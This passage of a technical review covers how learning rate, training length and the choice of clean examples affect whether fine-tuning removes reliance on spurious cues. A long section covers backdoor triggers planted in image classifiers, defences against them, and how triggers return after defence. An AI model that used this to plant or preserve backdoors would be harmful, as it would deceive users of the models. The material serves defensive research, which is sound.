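On CIFAR-10, this network is completely invariant to the box and much less accurate. If a large learning rate erased everything learned in the first round, fine-tuning would produce a network with about the same results. Its unshifted accuracy would be 28 points lower than with the medium rate when 60% of images had a box, and 20 points lower when 90% did.

The benefit of such a reset depends on the starting network. At 60%, it would double randomised-cue accuracy, from 23.6% to 47.5%. At 90%, the medium rate already gives 49.6% and much higher unshifted accuracy, so a reset would reduce both. On CIFAR-100, training from scratch gives higher randomised-cue accuracy than any result at the medium or small rate, but still only 16.4%.

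The Dominoes row shows a limitation of cue-absent training. The network trained from scratch was trained without clothing pictures, so it couldn't have learned that clothing predicts the class, and it scored the same whether or not the clothing matched. Yet adding a clothing picture lowered its accuracy from 48.5% to 31%, because the image then contained unfamiliar material. A gap between unshifted and randomised-cue accuracy can therefore come from distraction as well as from reliance on the cue. Comparing accuracy with matching and randomised cues distinguishes the two.

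These numbers are only a guide to what a large rate does in fine-tuning. Some features from the first round may survive the large updates, which would raise accuracy above 47.5%. Some reliance on the box may also survive, whereas a network that has never seen a box has none. Training length may also differ. Lubana and colleagues give 100 epochs for the network trained from scratch but do not state how long they ran plain fine-tuning on the clean set.

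### Why large steps cost accuracy

A gradient describes how the loss changes close to the current weights, so it becomes less reliable as the step gets longer. A long step can raise the loss even on the images used to compute the gradient. It also changes many useful weights, such as those that respond to wheels or ears, and training then has to rebuild these features from whatever data is available. Jain and colleagues saw something similar in their small language models, where a tenfold higher fine-tuning rate damaged the old counting mechanism more.

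A network trained at a high learning rate can recover what it loses when it has 50,000 images, but the clean set has only 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100. A large network can memorise so few images without learning features that work on new photographs, and once it fits them, little gradient remains for further improvement. The harm from a high rate therefore depends on how much clean data is available to repair it. High rates are not harmful in themselves, and Barsbey and colleagues connect them with robustness when the training data still contain the cue.

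One can estimate from the published numbers how much clean data a reset network would need. The table below lists unshifted accuracy by the total number of cue-free images each network was trained on across both rounds. The first row is the network trained from scratch, and the others are the networks fine-tuned at the small rate, which were also trained on tens of thousands of images with the cue.

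| Cue-free images seen | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 47.5 | 16.5 | 48.5 |
| 7,250 | 64.7 | 24.5 | 67.3 |
| 12,000 | 69.9 | 32.5 | 73.2 |
| 16,750 | 74.9 | 38.2 | 76.8 |
| 21,500 | 75.8 | 43.1 | 76.4 |

Accuracy rises with the number of cue-free images, with one small exception on Dominoes. The networks seem to have learned relatively little about shape from the images with a cue. If so, a network reset by a large learning rate would need between 7,000 and 12,000 clean images, three to five times the size of the actual clean set, to match the 67.2% reached with the medium rate at 90% boxes. The true number is probably higher, because the networks must have learned something from the photographs with boxes, and the network trained from scratch did not benefit from them.

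### Can longer training replace a higher rate?

If the gradient changes slowly during fine-tuning, the sum of the learning rates over all updates determines how far the weights move. A small learning rate with many updates then has the same effect as a large one with few.

The two-weight model from the previous section behaves like this. On a cue-absent set, the core feature outweighs the cue once S reaches about 19, whether the rate is 0.01 or 0.1. For small steps, the core weight w obeys

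dw/dS = 1 / (1 + e^w)

Starting from w = 1, this gives w + e^w = S + 1 + e. After 1,000 updates at a constant rate, or 100 epochs on the 2,500 images, the result is:

| Learning rate | S | Final core weight | Outweighs a cue weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.2 | No |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.4 | No |
| 0.1 | 100 | 4.6 | Yes |

A cosine schedule roughly halves S. Once S is large, the core weight w is close to the logarithm of S, so each extra unit of cue weight multiplies the training needed to outweigh the cue by about 2.7. Ten times as many epochs add only about 2.3 to w, so training longer is an inefficient way to outweigh a strong cue.

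In a deep network, rate and length stop being interchangeable once the loss curves sharply. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley with curvature h, each update multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηh. Take a gentle valley with h = 0.5 and a steep one with h = 50. The distance after training, as a multiple of the distance at the start, is:

| | 100 updates at 0.01 | 10 updates at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
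| Gentle valley | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Steep valley | practically 0 | about 1,000,000 |

S is 1 in both columns. In the gentle valley, the two schedules have the same effect. In the steep valley, the small rate lets the weights settle at the bottom and stay there however long training lasts, while the large rate drives them out. Real loss surfaces stop being bowl-shaped at some height, so the weights then come to rest in a flatter region, possibly with a loss barrier between it and the starting point.

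Random variation between batches adds a second difference. If each batch adds an independent random error of size σ to the gradient, these errors move the weights by about ησ√T after T updates at learning rate η. Raising the rate tenfold and shortening the run tenfold keeps ηT fixed but makes this movement about 3.2 times larger. A high rate therefore moves weights more even where the clean data don't push them in a consistent direction, which can weaken both unused cue detectors and useful features.

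Lubana and colleagues varied the rate at a fixed length, so their experiments allow only an indirect comparison of whether a higher rate can replace longer training. They fine-tuned on the full set of images without boxes for 100 epochs of about 196 updates each, using a stepped schedule and a starting rate of 0.01. This gives an S (the learning rate summed over updates) of about 87. On the 2,500 clean images, a starting rate of 0.1 with a cosine schedule gives an S of 50 over 100 epochs, or 10 over 20 epochs. Fine-tuning on the full set left reliance on the box largely in place despite the larger S, whereas the higher rate on the small set produced good invariance.

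This suggests that the size of the steps matters beyond their sum. However, the calculation assumes that "large" meant 0.1, "medium" meant 0.01 in both experiments, and the batch size was 256 throughout. The two image sets also differ. The full set includes images the network had already fitted in the first round, so the gradients on that set probably started smaller. A proper test would compare, say, 20 epochs at 0.1, 200 at 0.01 and 2,000 at 0.001 on the same clean set, and measure both accuracies for each.

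### How few clean examples can be enough

With a different kind of clean data, far fewer than 2,500 examples can change a model's behaviour. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) studied challenge datasets, which are test sets built to expose a weakness in models trained on a standard dataset. A model that fails on one may have a basic limitation, or its training data may never have covered such cases. To find out which, they trained the model further on a small amount of the challenge data.

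The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the original dataset and measure its accuracy on the original and the challenge test sets. The difference is the performance gap.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small number of challenge examples.
3. Stop when accuracy on held-out original data has not improved for five epochs.
4. Measure both accuracies again, and repeat with different numbers of examples. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so that differences between sizes do not come from drawing entirely different examples.

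Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In the first, the accuracy gap between the original and challenge test sets closes and accuracy on the original set does not fall, which suggests that the original training data lacked variety. In the second, accuracy doesn't change on either set, which they take as a sign of a weakness in the model. In the third, accuracy on the original set falls, whatever happens on the challenge set.

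They applied this to six challenge sets. Five test natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and for these they used two networks, ESIM and a decomposable attention model. The sixth, Adversarial SQuAD, tests whether a network can find the answer to a question in a passage, and for this they used BiDAF and QANet.

| Challenge set | Change to the examples | Result of fine-tuning |
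|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | 100 examples close over 90% of ESIM's gap, original accuracy stays high |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Same as for word overlap |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change on either test set |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little change on either test set |
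| Numerical reasoning | Sentences about quantities | 100 examples (ESIM) or 750 (decomposable attention) close the gap, original accuracy falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence added to the end of the passage | 400 examples close over 60% of BiDAF's gap, original accuracy falls by 7% |

The negation set is the closest to a spurious cue. Words such as "not" had led models to predict a contradiction, and the challenge set adds these words to every example regardless of label. If the labels are balanced, this is a cue-balanced clean set. Only 100 such sentences had a large effect, while 2,500 images without boxes had little effect at a small learning rate. The two-weight model would predict a difference like this, but the comparison is loose because the tasks, networks and cues all differ.

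The result also covers only one wording of negation. The training and test examples in the negation set contain the same added phrase, "and false is not true", so a model can close the gap by learning to ignore that phrase while still treating other negations as a sign of contradiction. Testing the fine-tuned model on negations in other wordings would show whether this happened.

Liu and colleagues suspected this kind of learning on Adversarial SQuAD. The misleading sentence always comes last, so the model could learn to ignore the end of the passage. That helps on the challenge set but hurts on ordinary passages, where the last sentence may contain the answer. The numerical reasoning set has a similar flaw, since three simple rules correctly label over 80% of its examples. For instance, 35% of the examples contain "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those have the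 label "neutral". A model could plausibly learn a few such rules from 100 examples, but not arithmetic.

So the clean set can introduce a new spurious cue. The fall in accuracy on original data then has a different cause from the one in the box experiments, where the clean images were ordinary photographs but there were too few of them. More clean data of the same kind would help to rebuild lost features, but if the clean data contain a shortcut, adding more would only strengthen it. Unbalanced labels are a simple example. In one challenge set, on antonyms, every label is "contradiction", and Liu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on such data just teaches a model to give the majority answer.

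The learning rate also affects how to interpret the second outcome, an unchanged score. After fine-tuning at a rate of 0.001, networks that relied on the box still failed whenever it was misleading, but the same architecture became invariant to the box at a large rate. The failures at 0.001 could therefore be mistaken for a weakness of the model. An unchanged score shows a limitation of the model only if the score also stays unchanged with stronger settings and a clean set that contains the cue.

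### Which clean examples to use

All the networks that Liu and colleagues tested were small by later standards. In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) used Adversarial SQuAD again, this time to test ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained language model. After three epochs of training on ordinary SQuAD, the model answered 78% of ordinary questions exactly right, but only 62.7% of adversarial ones. Of the 1,787 adversarial examples, 728 contained a distracting sentence. The model got about 45% of these right, compared with 74.7% of the rest.

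The distractors tended to share many words with the question. When asked where Super Bowl 50 took place, the model answered correctly until the passage included the sentence "Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago", and then it answered Chicago. Chen and Tanrikulu infer that it had learned to look for the answer in whichever sentence most resembles the question. This works well on SQuAD, where people wrote the questions while looking at the passage.

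They compared three ways to choose the clean set: drawing examples at random from the challenge set, drawing only from the examples with distractors, and taking the most ambiguous examples. To find the ambiguous ones, they trained the model on the challenge set for five epochs and recorded how much the quality of its answer to each question varied between epochs. The clean sets ranged from 100 to 700 examples, and fine-tuning lasted one epoch.

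Chen and Tanrikulu also made a version of the challenge set with the sentences of each passage in random order, so that a model couldn't gain from the shortcut Liu and colleagues suspected, skipping the last sentence. They report that choosing ambiguous examples improved accuracy on the challenge set faster than ordinary inoculation, with better accuracy on other question-answering data and less overfitting.

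If that holds more widely, the choice of examples can reduce how much accuracy on unshifted data is lost in gaining robustness, without any change to the learning rate. But finding the ambiguous examples requires five epochs of training on the labelled challenge set they are chosen from, so the method reduces the number of examples used for fine-tuning but not the number that someone has to write and label.

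## The same trade-off when the cue is a planted trigger

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants the cue on purpose, adding a pattern called a trigger to a small share of the training images and usually relabelling them as a chosen target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns images with the trigger to the target class. Fine-tuning on a small clean set is a standard defence, and the survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) treats it as a separate category. The defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so the clean set is cue-absent.

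### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target class. It works like the randomised-image accuracy in the box tests. With ten classes, a network that ignores the trigger scores about 10%, or close to 0% if the test leaves out images of the target class. Clean accuracy, the unshifted accuracy of earlier sections, is accuracy on images without the trigger.

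Triggers are much rarer than most natural cues. In the box experiments, most training images had a box, whereas an attacker may poison 1% or less. The network has therefore learned the core features well from the clean images, which it already fits so closely that they produce only small gradients. Triggers are also artificial, so researchers can add them to any test image and measure their effect directly.

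A trigger is useless for the task, so ignoring it does not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, whereas ignoring a natural cue such as grass can. If clean accuracy falls, the likely causes are damaged features or overfitting to the small clean set used for fine-tuning.

### When plain fine-tuning fails

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested how the outcome of fine-tuning depends on the poisoning rate, the share of training images with the trigger. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of trigger, including a checkerboard patch in the corner and a faint Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 1,000 clean images at learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and compared results at a clean accuracy of around 92%.

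Fine-tuning worked well when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the images, but it mostly failed at 5% and below. At poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the average attack success rate fell only from 90% to 74%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 92.6%. The corner patch still worked on more than 99% of images. Higher learning rates worked slightly better against the blended picture, but Min and colleagues considered the loss of clean accuracy too large. This is consistent with the box experiments, where any loss of accuracy from a higher learning rate also had to begin above 0.01.

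To explain the effect of the poisoning rate, Min and colleagues plotted the networks' internal features. At a rate of 10%, images with the blended trigger formed their own cluster, but at 1% they lay among the genuine images of the target class. In the 1% case, any last layer that correctly classifies the genuine images will also assign the triggered images to the target class, unless training changes the features it receives. These plots reduce many dimensions to two, so they are only suggestive.

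Fine-tuning on more clean data may not remove a planted trigger. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that plain fine-tuning on all the available clean images left most triggers working, and that moving the weights further from their starting point helped.

### Feature shift tuning

Min and colleagues first tried two simple ways to force the features to change. Both replace the last layer's weights with random ones. One then trains the whole network, and the other freezes the random last layer and trains everything below it. Their main method, feature shift tuning, has three steps:

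1. Save the last layer's weights as w_old and replace them with random weights w.
2. Train the whole network on the clean set, with the penalty α⟨w, w_old⟩ added to the loss. The inner product ⟨w, w_old⟩ is positive when the two sets of weights point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. The factor α sets the strength of the penalty.
3. After each update, rescale w to the length of w_old. Without this step, training could keep lowering the penalty just by making w longer.

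The old last layer connected certain features to the target class. If the new last layer's weights point away from the old ones, the lower layers have to change the features they produce to keep classifying clean images correctly. Training on the clean set doesn't force the trigger's features to shift along with those of the target class.

The table gives averages over the four triggers at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, in per cent:

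| Fine-tuning method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 89.9 |
| Last layer only | 94.4 | 90.9 |
| Whole network | 92.6 | 74.4 |
| Whole network, starting from a random last layer | 93.6 | 52.6 |
| All but a frozen, random last layer | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Feature shift tuning | 93.3 | 0.4 |

Feature shift tuning beats plain fine-tuning on both robustness to the trigger and accuracy on clean data, so it improves the trade-off between them. It took 10 epochs, and the attack success rate stayed below 2% overall even with only 50 clean images.

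Clean accuracy fell more for larger pretrained models. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, feature shift tuning lowered the clean accuracy of a Swin Transformer from 85.2% to 79.7%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Fine-tuning from a random last layer without the penalty worked about as well on these datasets. Clean accuracy was slightly higher, and attack success rates averaged 1.9% and 0.4%. Min and colleagues set α to only 0.001 there, compared with 0.2 on CIFAR-10, so the new last layer was probably the main reason the attacks failed.

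### Large learning rates on a schedule

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, kept the ordinary loss and changed only the learning rate. In their tests, with 10% of the training images poisoned, a constant rate of 0.1 stopped the trigger from working within one epoch but lowered clean accuracy. Small rates preserved accuracy but could leave the trigger working after 100 epochs.

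Super-fine-tuning alternates between high and low learning rates. The rate rises linearly from 0.0003 to 0.1, drops back and rises again. After ten epochs, the peak falls to 0.001 for the rest of training. The high rates are meant to remove the network's learned response to the trigger, and the low rates to preserve its accuracy on clean images.

On CIFAR-10, this schedule cut the attack success rate of a blended trigger from 99.8% to 8.1%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%. Sha and colleagues regard 8.1% as about what clean images would give. Conventional fine-tuning, at the learning rate used in initial training, left the attack success rate at 97.8% after 100 epochs.

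However, the clean set in this test was a clean version of the whole training set, so the network had plenty of data to recover any lost accuracy. With only 10% of that data (5,000 images), the same schedule left the blended trigger working on 95.4% of images. The smaller set provides fewer updates per epoch, which may partly explain this. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 removed almost all triggers, but in the blended case it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 88.1%. The schedule therefore greatly reduces the accuracy lost to high learning rates when clean data are plentiful, but the trade-off returns when they are scarce.

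### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) looked at individual neurons to see why plain fine-tuning fails to remove a backdoor. Neurons that responded strongly to the trigger tended to have large weights. Fine-tuning barely changed these weights because the network already fitted the clean images, so all the gradients were small.

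Sharpness-aware minimisation changes how training computes each update. It first shifts the weights by a small amount ε that raises the loss on the current batch. It then computes the gradient at this worse point and applies it to the original weights:

w ← w − η·∇L(w + ε), where ε = ρ·T²∇L(w) / ‖T∇L(w)‖

Here L is the loss on the clean batch, ρ controls the size of the shift, and T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. If two weights have the same gradient but one is three times as large, its shift is nine times as large. The larger shifts are meant to disturb the large weights that carry the response to the trigger.

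Sharpness-aware fine-tuning would not help in the earlier two-weight model, because the gradient on the cue weight would still be zero at the shifted point. It can weaken a trigger only through weights that also affect how the network responds to clean images.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with up to ten kinds of attack at a poisoning rate of 10%. The clean sets contained 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. The averages, in per cent, were:

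| Dataset | Fine-tuning method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 91.2 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 91.8 | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sharpness-aware | 92.1 | 2.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | None | 56.4 | 89.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Plain | 55.8 | 41.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Sharpness-aware | 52.2 | 1.2 |

The method did not lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it lowered it by about four points on Tiny ImageNet. When Zhu and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 clean set to 500 images, the average attack success rate stayed near 2%, but clean accuracy fell to 90.4%. Having less clean data therefore hurt accuracy more than it hurt trigger removal.

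The method did less well against rarer triggers. Min and colleagues tested a simplified version on CIFAR-10, which they wrote themselves because the original code was not yet public. They tested it almost entirely at poisoning rates of 5% or less, and the attack success rate afterwards still averaged 22%. Training only the last layer this way also seems insufficient, since *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) found no satisfactory result at any size of clean set it tried.

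### Why results differ between studies

The poisoning rate does not fully explain when plain fine-tuning fails. Min and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning worked against a blended trigger when 10% of the training data was poisoned. At the same poisoning rate, the attack still succeeded 82% of the time after fine-tuning in Zhu and colleagues' network, and 98% of the time in Sha and colleagues' network.

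Whether fine-tuning removes a trigger may also depend on how the network was originally trained. *TARE* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning settings (a learning rate of 0.01, 100 epochs and 5% clean data) to two groups of poisoned networks whose original training had differed. The average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 1.5% in one group and 36.9% in the other. A difference in the original learning rate could not explain this gap by itself, and the paper does not identify the cause.

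Measuring the loss in performance also requires a comparison. *When the World Lies* (2026) fine-tuned a poisoned model and a matching model that had never seen the trigger. Both were world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. The score for each is the total reward earned by a controller trained inside it.

| Clean data | Learning rate | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Never-poisoned model, no trigger |
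|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952 | 17 | 957 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811 | 65 | 863 |
| Full | 0.003 | 648 | 670 | 156 |
| Low | 0.0001 | 964 | 49 | 957 |
| Low | 0.001 | 959 | 120 | 890 |
| Low | 0.003 | 52 | 59 | 51 |

Only the highest learning rate closed the gap between the scores with and without the trigger. With little clean data, it did so by making the model nearly useless. The never-poisoned model did just as badly, so the learning rate caused the damage rather than the trigger. With the full data, the poisoned model kept a much higher score than the never-poisoned one. There is no obvious reason for poisoning to help, which suggests that results at this rate are unstable.

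Defences for other tasks also depend on the amount of clean data. When *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) cut the clean set from 5% of the training data to 1.25%, the median attack success rate against its best defence rose from 16.3% to 26.9% on a dataset of everyday photographs and from 3.7% to 10.8% on traffic signs.

### Triggers that come back

A network with a low attack success rate can still retain the features behind the trigger. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained defended networks for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. The attack success rate rose quickly after every practical defence they tested. For networks defended with feature shift tuning, it recovered by about 85 points on average. Networks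 that had never been poisoned did not learn the trigger from the same training, so the defended ones must have retained something that made it easier to learn.

Sha and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2022. When trained on data in which 10% of the images had a corner patch, a defended network relearned the trigger within two epochs, while a network never trained on the trigger needed seven.

A trigger can regain its effect during fine-tuning on clean images alone. In 2023 experiments on traffic signs, Min and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose again as clean fine-tuning continued after either of the two simpler methods with a random last layer. With feature shift tuning, it stayed low throughout. The two-weight model with a shared weight is an example of how the trigger's effect could return.

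These defences therefore seem to suppress the response to the trigger more than they remove it. That may be enough if nobody trains the network again, but not if others fine-tune it on unchecked data. Reliance on natural cues could return more easily than the response to a planted trigger, because ordinary data often contain those cues.

One method in the 2024 experiments did prevent the trigger's return, but it requires the defender to know the trigger. Min and colleagues fine-tuned networks on images that contained the real trigger but had correct labels. On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, the average attack success rate was 1.3% after this fine-tuning and only 2.2% after the attempt to bring the trigger back. This fits the earlier contrast between cue-absent and cue-balanced clean sets.

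Min and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line from the defended weights back to the poisoned ones. When the defence was fine-tuning with the real trigger, the trigger started working again only after the weights had moved more than 80% of the way back. With the other defences, the attack success rate passed 20% soon after the halfway point.

Path-aware minimisation builds on this result and needs only an estimate of the trigger. It adds the estimated trigger to clean images, keeps the correct labels, and computes each gradient at a point between the current weights and the poisoned weights. It then applies that gradient to the current weights, pushing them further from the poisoned network. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, the attack success rate was 2.2% after this defence and 4.6% after the attempt to bring the trigger back, while clean accuracy fell from 94.6%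 to 92.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2%, and the attack success rate still rose to 7.5%. Larger steps towards the poisoned weights gave better protection but lowered clean accuracy further.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested path-aware minimisation on a vision transformer. The technique stopped some conventional triggers from returning, including corner patches, but was unreliable against others, such as wave patterns across the whole image. Only the paper's new method withstood attacks designed to evade the defences.

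## Training settings when the data still contain the cue

Ordinary training data often include a few examples where the cue points to the wrong label, such as waterbirds photographed on land. A network that follows the cue gets these examples wrong, and the resulting gradients weaken its response to the cue. Whether they weaken it enough depends on the learning rate, class weights, training length and regularisation strength.

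### Larger learning rates

Barsbey and colleagues trained networks on such data at a wide range of learning rates, up to the point where training diverged or test accuracy dropped by more than 25%. In most experiments, the rate stayed constant during each run, and training continued until the network classified every training example correctly. The cue in the test images was unrelated to the label, so the results are randomised-cue accuracies.

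In the four main datasets, 2.5% or 10% of the training examples conflicted with the cue. For fully connected networks, Barsbey and colleagues raised the share to 25% on the two harder datasets. The supplement by Barsbey and colleagues lists the lowest and highest accuracy across all the rates, in per cent:

| Dataset | Cue | Conflicting examples | Fully connected | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
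| Colored MNIST | Colour of the digit | 2.5% | 72.7–76.1 | 68.3–91.5 | 55.7–86.4 |
| Double MNIST | A second, brighter digit | 2.5% | 69.3–72.5 | 85.4–95.6 | 42.0–95.7 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | A digit joined to the photograph | 10% (25%) | 35.2–35.4 | 26.2–47.5 | 23.3–34.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Type of image corruption | 10% (25%) | 46.9–51.9 | 35.2–47.8 | 36.3–45.5 |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. For ResNet-18, the rates ranged from 0.001 to a maximum between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the dataset. The learning rate affected accuracy much more in the ResNets than in the fully connected networks. On Colored MNIST, it changed accuracy by about 3 points in a fully connected network, 23 in ResNet-18 and 31 in ResNet-50.

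The gain was smaller on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. A pretrained Swin Transformer had a worst-group accuracy between 40.9% and 48.2% at learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.0001. Barsbey and colleagues don't report average accuracy alongside these figures. They describe hair colour as the cue and gender as the core feature. Other studies of CelebA do the reverse, so their results are not directly comparable.

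On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have no planted cue, higher rates also improved ordinary test accuracy and made the networks' predictions depend less on the background. Robustness and unshifted accuracy therefore seem to improve together over much of the range. However, these networks were trained on at least 50,000 images, and the study excluded the rates at which accuracy collapsed, where a trade-off would be easiest to see.

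The high learning rate is needed only early in training. When Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.1 and later cut it to 0.001, 1,000 updates at the high rate gave almost the full benefit. That is two epochs at their batch size of 100. Training longer at a low rate did not give the same benefit. On Colored MNIST, accuracy hardly changed after the network had fitted the training data, at either a high or a low rate.

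### Comparison with other settings

Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings one at a time in ResNet-18. L1 and L2 penalties add the sum of the weights' absolute values or of their squares to the loss. Focal loss reduces the loss on examples that the network already classifies correctly with confidence. The sharpness-aware training was an adaptive version of the method described earlier for removing triggers. The highest randomised-cue accuracies, in per cent, were:

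| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2 | 47.5 | 96.4 |
| Batch size | 90.3 | 46.2 | 96.6 |
| Momentum | 91.2 | 46.4 | 95.7 |
| L1 penalty | 90.3 | 46.1 | 95.9 |
| L2 penalty | 89.7 | 47.1 | 97.1 |
| Focal loss | 91.8 | 40.4 | 95.9 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 91.0 | 34.1 | 95.8 |
| L2 penalty at a high learning rate | 94.3 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

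The learning rate ranked first among the single settings on two datasets, but mostly by a small margin, and an L2 penalty or a different batch size did slightly better on Double MNIST. Barsbey and colleagues also favor high learning rates because they consistently combined robustness with stronger use of the core feature and with compressibility, meaning the network kept more of its accuracy after some of its neurons were removed.

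Two of the other settings, momentum and batch size, are closely related to the learning rate η. With momentum β, each gradient eventually moves the weights by η/(1 − β) times its size, so raising β from 0.1 to 0.99, the range in this comparison, multiplies the effective learning rate by 90. Smaller batches make the gradients noisier and allow more updates per epoch. The L2 penalty seems to have a partly different effect, since adding it to a high learning rate further improved accuracy on all three datasets.

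### Confident mistakes

In the proposed explanation, networks tend to learn simple cues early, whatever the learning rate, so at first they classify most examples correctly but misclassify those that conflict with the cue. A large learning rate then makes the weights, and therefore the outputs, grow quickly. The larger outputs don't change the predictions, but they make the network more confident, including when it is wrong.

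Suppose that all outputs grow by a factor k. For an example with a positive margin α, the logistic loss falls to about e^(−αk). For an example with a negative margin −β, it rises to about βk. If there are n_c conflicting examples and n_a that agree with the cue, the ratio of their total losses is about

(n_c·β·k) / (n_a·e^(−αk))

which grows in proportion to k·e^(αk). The conflicting examples end up with nearly all of the loss, however rare they are.

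For instance, suppose 10% of the examples conflict with the cue and have a margin of −2, while the rest have a margin of +2. The loss is log(1 + e²) = 2.127 on each conflicting example and log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127 on each of the others. The conflicting examples therefore account for 0.213 / (0.213 + 0.114), or about 65%, of the total loss. Tripling the outputs changes the two losses to 6.002 and 0.0025, which raises that share to 99.6%.

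The weights respond to the gradient rather than to the loss itself, so it is worth computing both shares:

| Conflicting examples | Margins | Share of the loss | Share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2 and +2 | 65% | 45% |
| 10% | −6 and +6 | 99.6% | 98% |
| 2.5% | −2 and +2 | 30% | 16% |
| 2.5% | −6 and +6 | 98.4% | 91% |

The earlier two-weight model has these margins when it uses only the cue, with w_n = 0 and w_c = 2. If 10% of the examples conflict with the cue, they provide 45% of the total push on the cue weight. The other examples provide the remaining 55% in the opposite direction, so the weight keeps growing. When w_c is 6, the conflicting examples provide 98% of the push, and the weight falls.

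Even at a low learning rate, the two-weight model would eventually learn to rely on the core feature, because it cannot fit the conflicting examples any other way. A deep network can instead memorise those examples and keep using the cue for the rest. Barsbey and colleagues argue that a low learning rate allows this, whereas at a high rate the large gradients from confident mistakes repeatedly break up the parts of the network that detect the cue.

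Their evidence is suggestive. Across datasets, randomised-cue accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from conflicting examples during training. They also tracked individual neurons at a learning rate of 0.1. After about ten updates, nearly all the neurons that responded more to the class than to the cue kept doing so until the end of training, while those that responded more to the cue often changed.

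These results don't isolate the cause, because a high learning rate changes many things besides the distribution of the loss. Focal loss is a more direct test, since it gives more weight to mistakes without changing the learning rate. It nearly matched a high learning rate on both digit datasets but fell 7 points short on MNIST-CIFAR, so the weighting of mistakes may be only part of the explanation.

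The mechanism also needs examples that conflict with the cue, and a cue-absent clean set has none. The benefit that Barsbey and colleagues found therefore need not carry over to fine-tuning on such a set. If a high learning rate makes a network robust there, as it did in the box experiments, it must do so in some other way, such as by disrupting the old features. A cue-balanced clean set has so many conflicting examples that a high rate is hardly needed for them to make up most of the loss. With two classes, half of the examples conflict with the cue, and they already account for 94% of the loss when their margins are −2 and those of the other examples are +2.

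### Balancing classes and training too long

Instead of relying on the learning rate, one can deliberately give rare examples more weight. The simplest methods balance the classes, which requires only the ordinary labels. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared three of them:

- Subsetting randomly removes examples from the larger classes until all classes are the same size.
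- Upsampling keeps all the data but draws examples from each class equally often.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes.

They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a pretrained image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. In CelebA, the label is whether a person is blond and the cue is gender. In CivilComments, the cue is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. The learning rate started at 0.00001, and training lasted 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on the other two datasets, long enough to fit the training data almost completely.

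With upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell as training continued, until it was no better than without class balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfit the smallest group in the smaller class. In CelebA, this group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. If an epoch draws as many images as the dataset contains, 20 epochs of upsampling show the network each image of a blond person about 67 times and every other image about 12 times. The network can then memorise the images of blond men instead of learning to recognise their hair colour.

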